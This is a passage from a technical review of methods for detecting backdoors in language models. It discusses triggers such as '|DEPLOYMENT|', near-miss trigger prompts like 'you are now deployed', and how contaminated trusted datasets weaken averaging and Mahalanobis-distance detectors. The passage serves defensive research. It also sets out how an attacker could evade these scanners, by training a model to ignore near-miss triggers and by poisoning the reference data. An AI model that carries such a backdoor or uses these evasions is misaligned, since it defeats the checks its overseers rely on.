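They also focus on fixed phrases. An approximate match is often enough, since parts of the real trigger activated the backdoor in many of their models. However, an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can still give a clue in such cases. For a model triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, the method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed". For a model triggered by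 lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method found prompts that ask the model to play an archaic character. None of these prompts activated the backdoor, so a scanner that kept only working triggers would have discarded them.

### When the trusted text is contaminated

An attacker has little opportunity to tamper with two short texts or 27 questions that the defender writes herself. Contamination becomes a risk again when she takes her prompts from existing data. For the insecure-code models, Bullwinkel and colleagues drew 20 prompts from the test set used to evaluate the backdoor. They sampled from both of its classes, which appear to be triggered and untriggered prompts, and don't say that they removed the trigger first. If they left it in, the model would already have written insecure code for about half the prompts, so a real trigger would have changed its behaviour less.

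Keenan and colleagues deliberately contaminated a trusted set. They report that detection degrades gracefully when up to 5% of the examples contain the same trigger, but the main text gives no figures and doesn't say whether the model handled images or language.

Averaging would explain such a result. Suppose a triggered prompt has a correlation of 0.1 with clean trusted examples and 0.9 with triggered ones. If 5% of the trusted set is triggered, the prompt's average correlation rises only to 0.14. A detector that used the highest single correlation would fail with one triggered example in the set, because the score would rise to 0.9.

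A calculation suggests that the Mahalanobis distance should be more fragile. In a layer with 4,096 activations, the width of Llama 3.1's layers, an ordinary prompt has a squared distance of about 4,096, give or take 90, if activations follow a bell curve. If the trigger shifts the activations by the same amount in every prompt, a large enough shift stands out clearly when the reference data is clean. With 5% contamination, the measured shift can't exceed 4.4 standard deviations, the same limit as for a contaminated record of actions. It then adds at most 19 to the squared distance, which is well within the ordinary variation. A random sample of web text would rarely be that contaminated, but in the 1,000-example fine-tuning dataset that Souly and colleagues poisoned, between 5% and 9% of the examples carried the trigger by the time the attack worked reliably.
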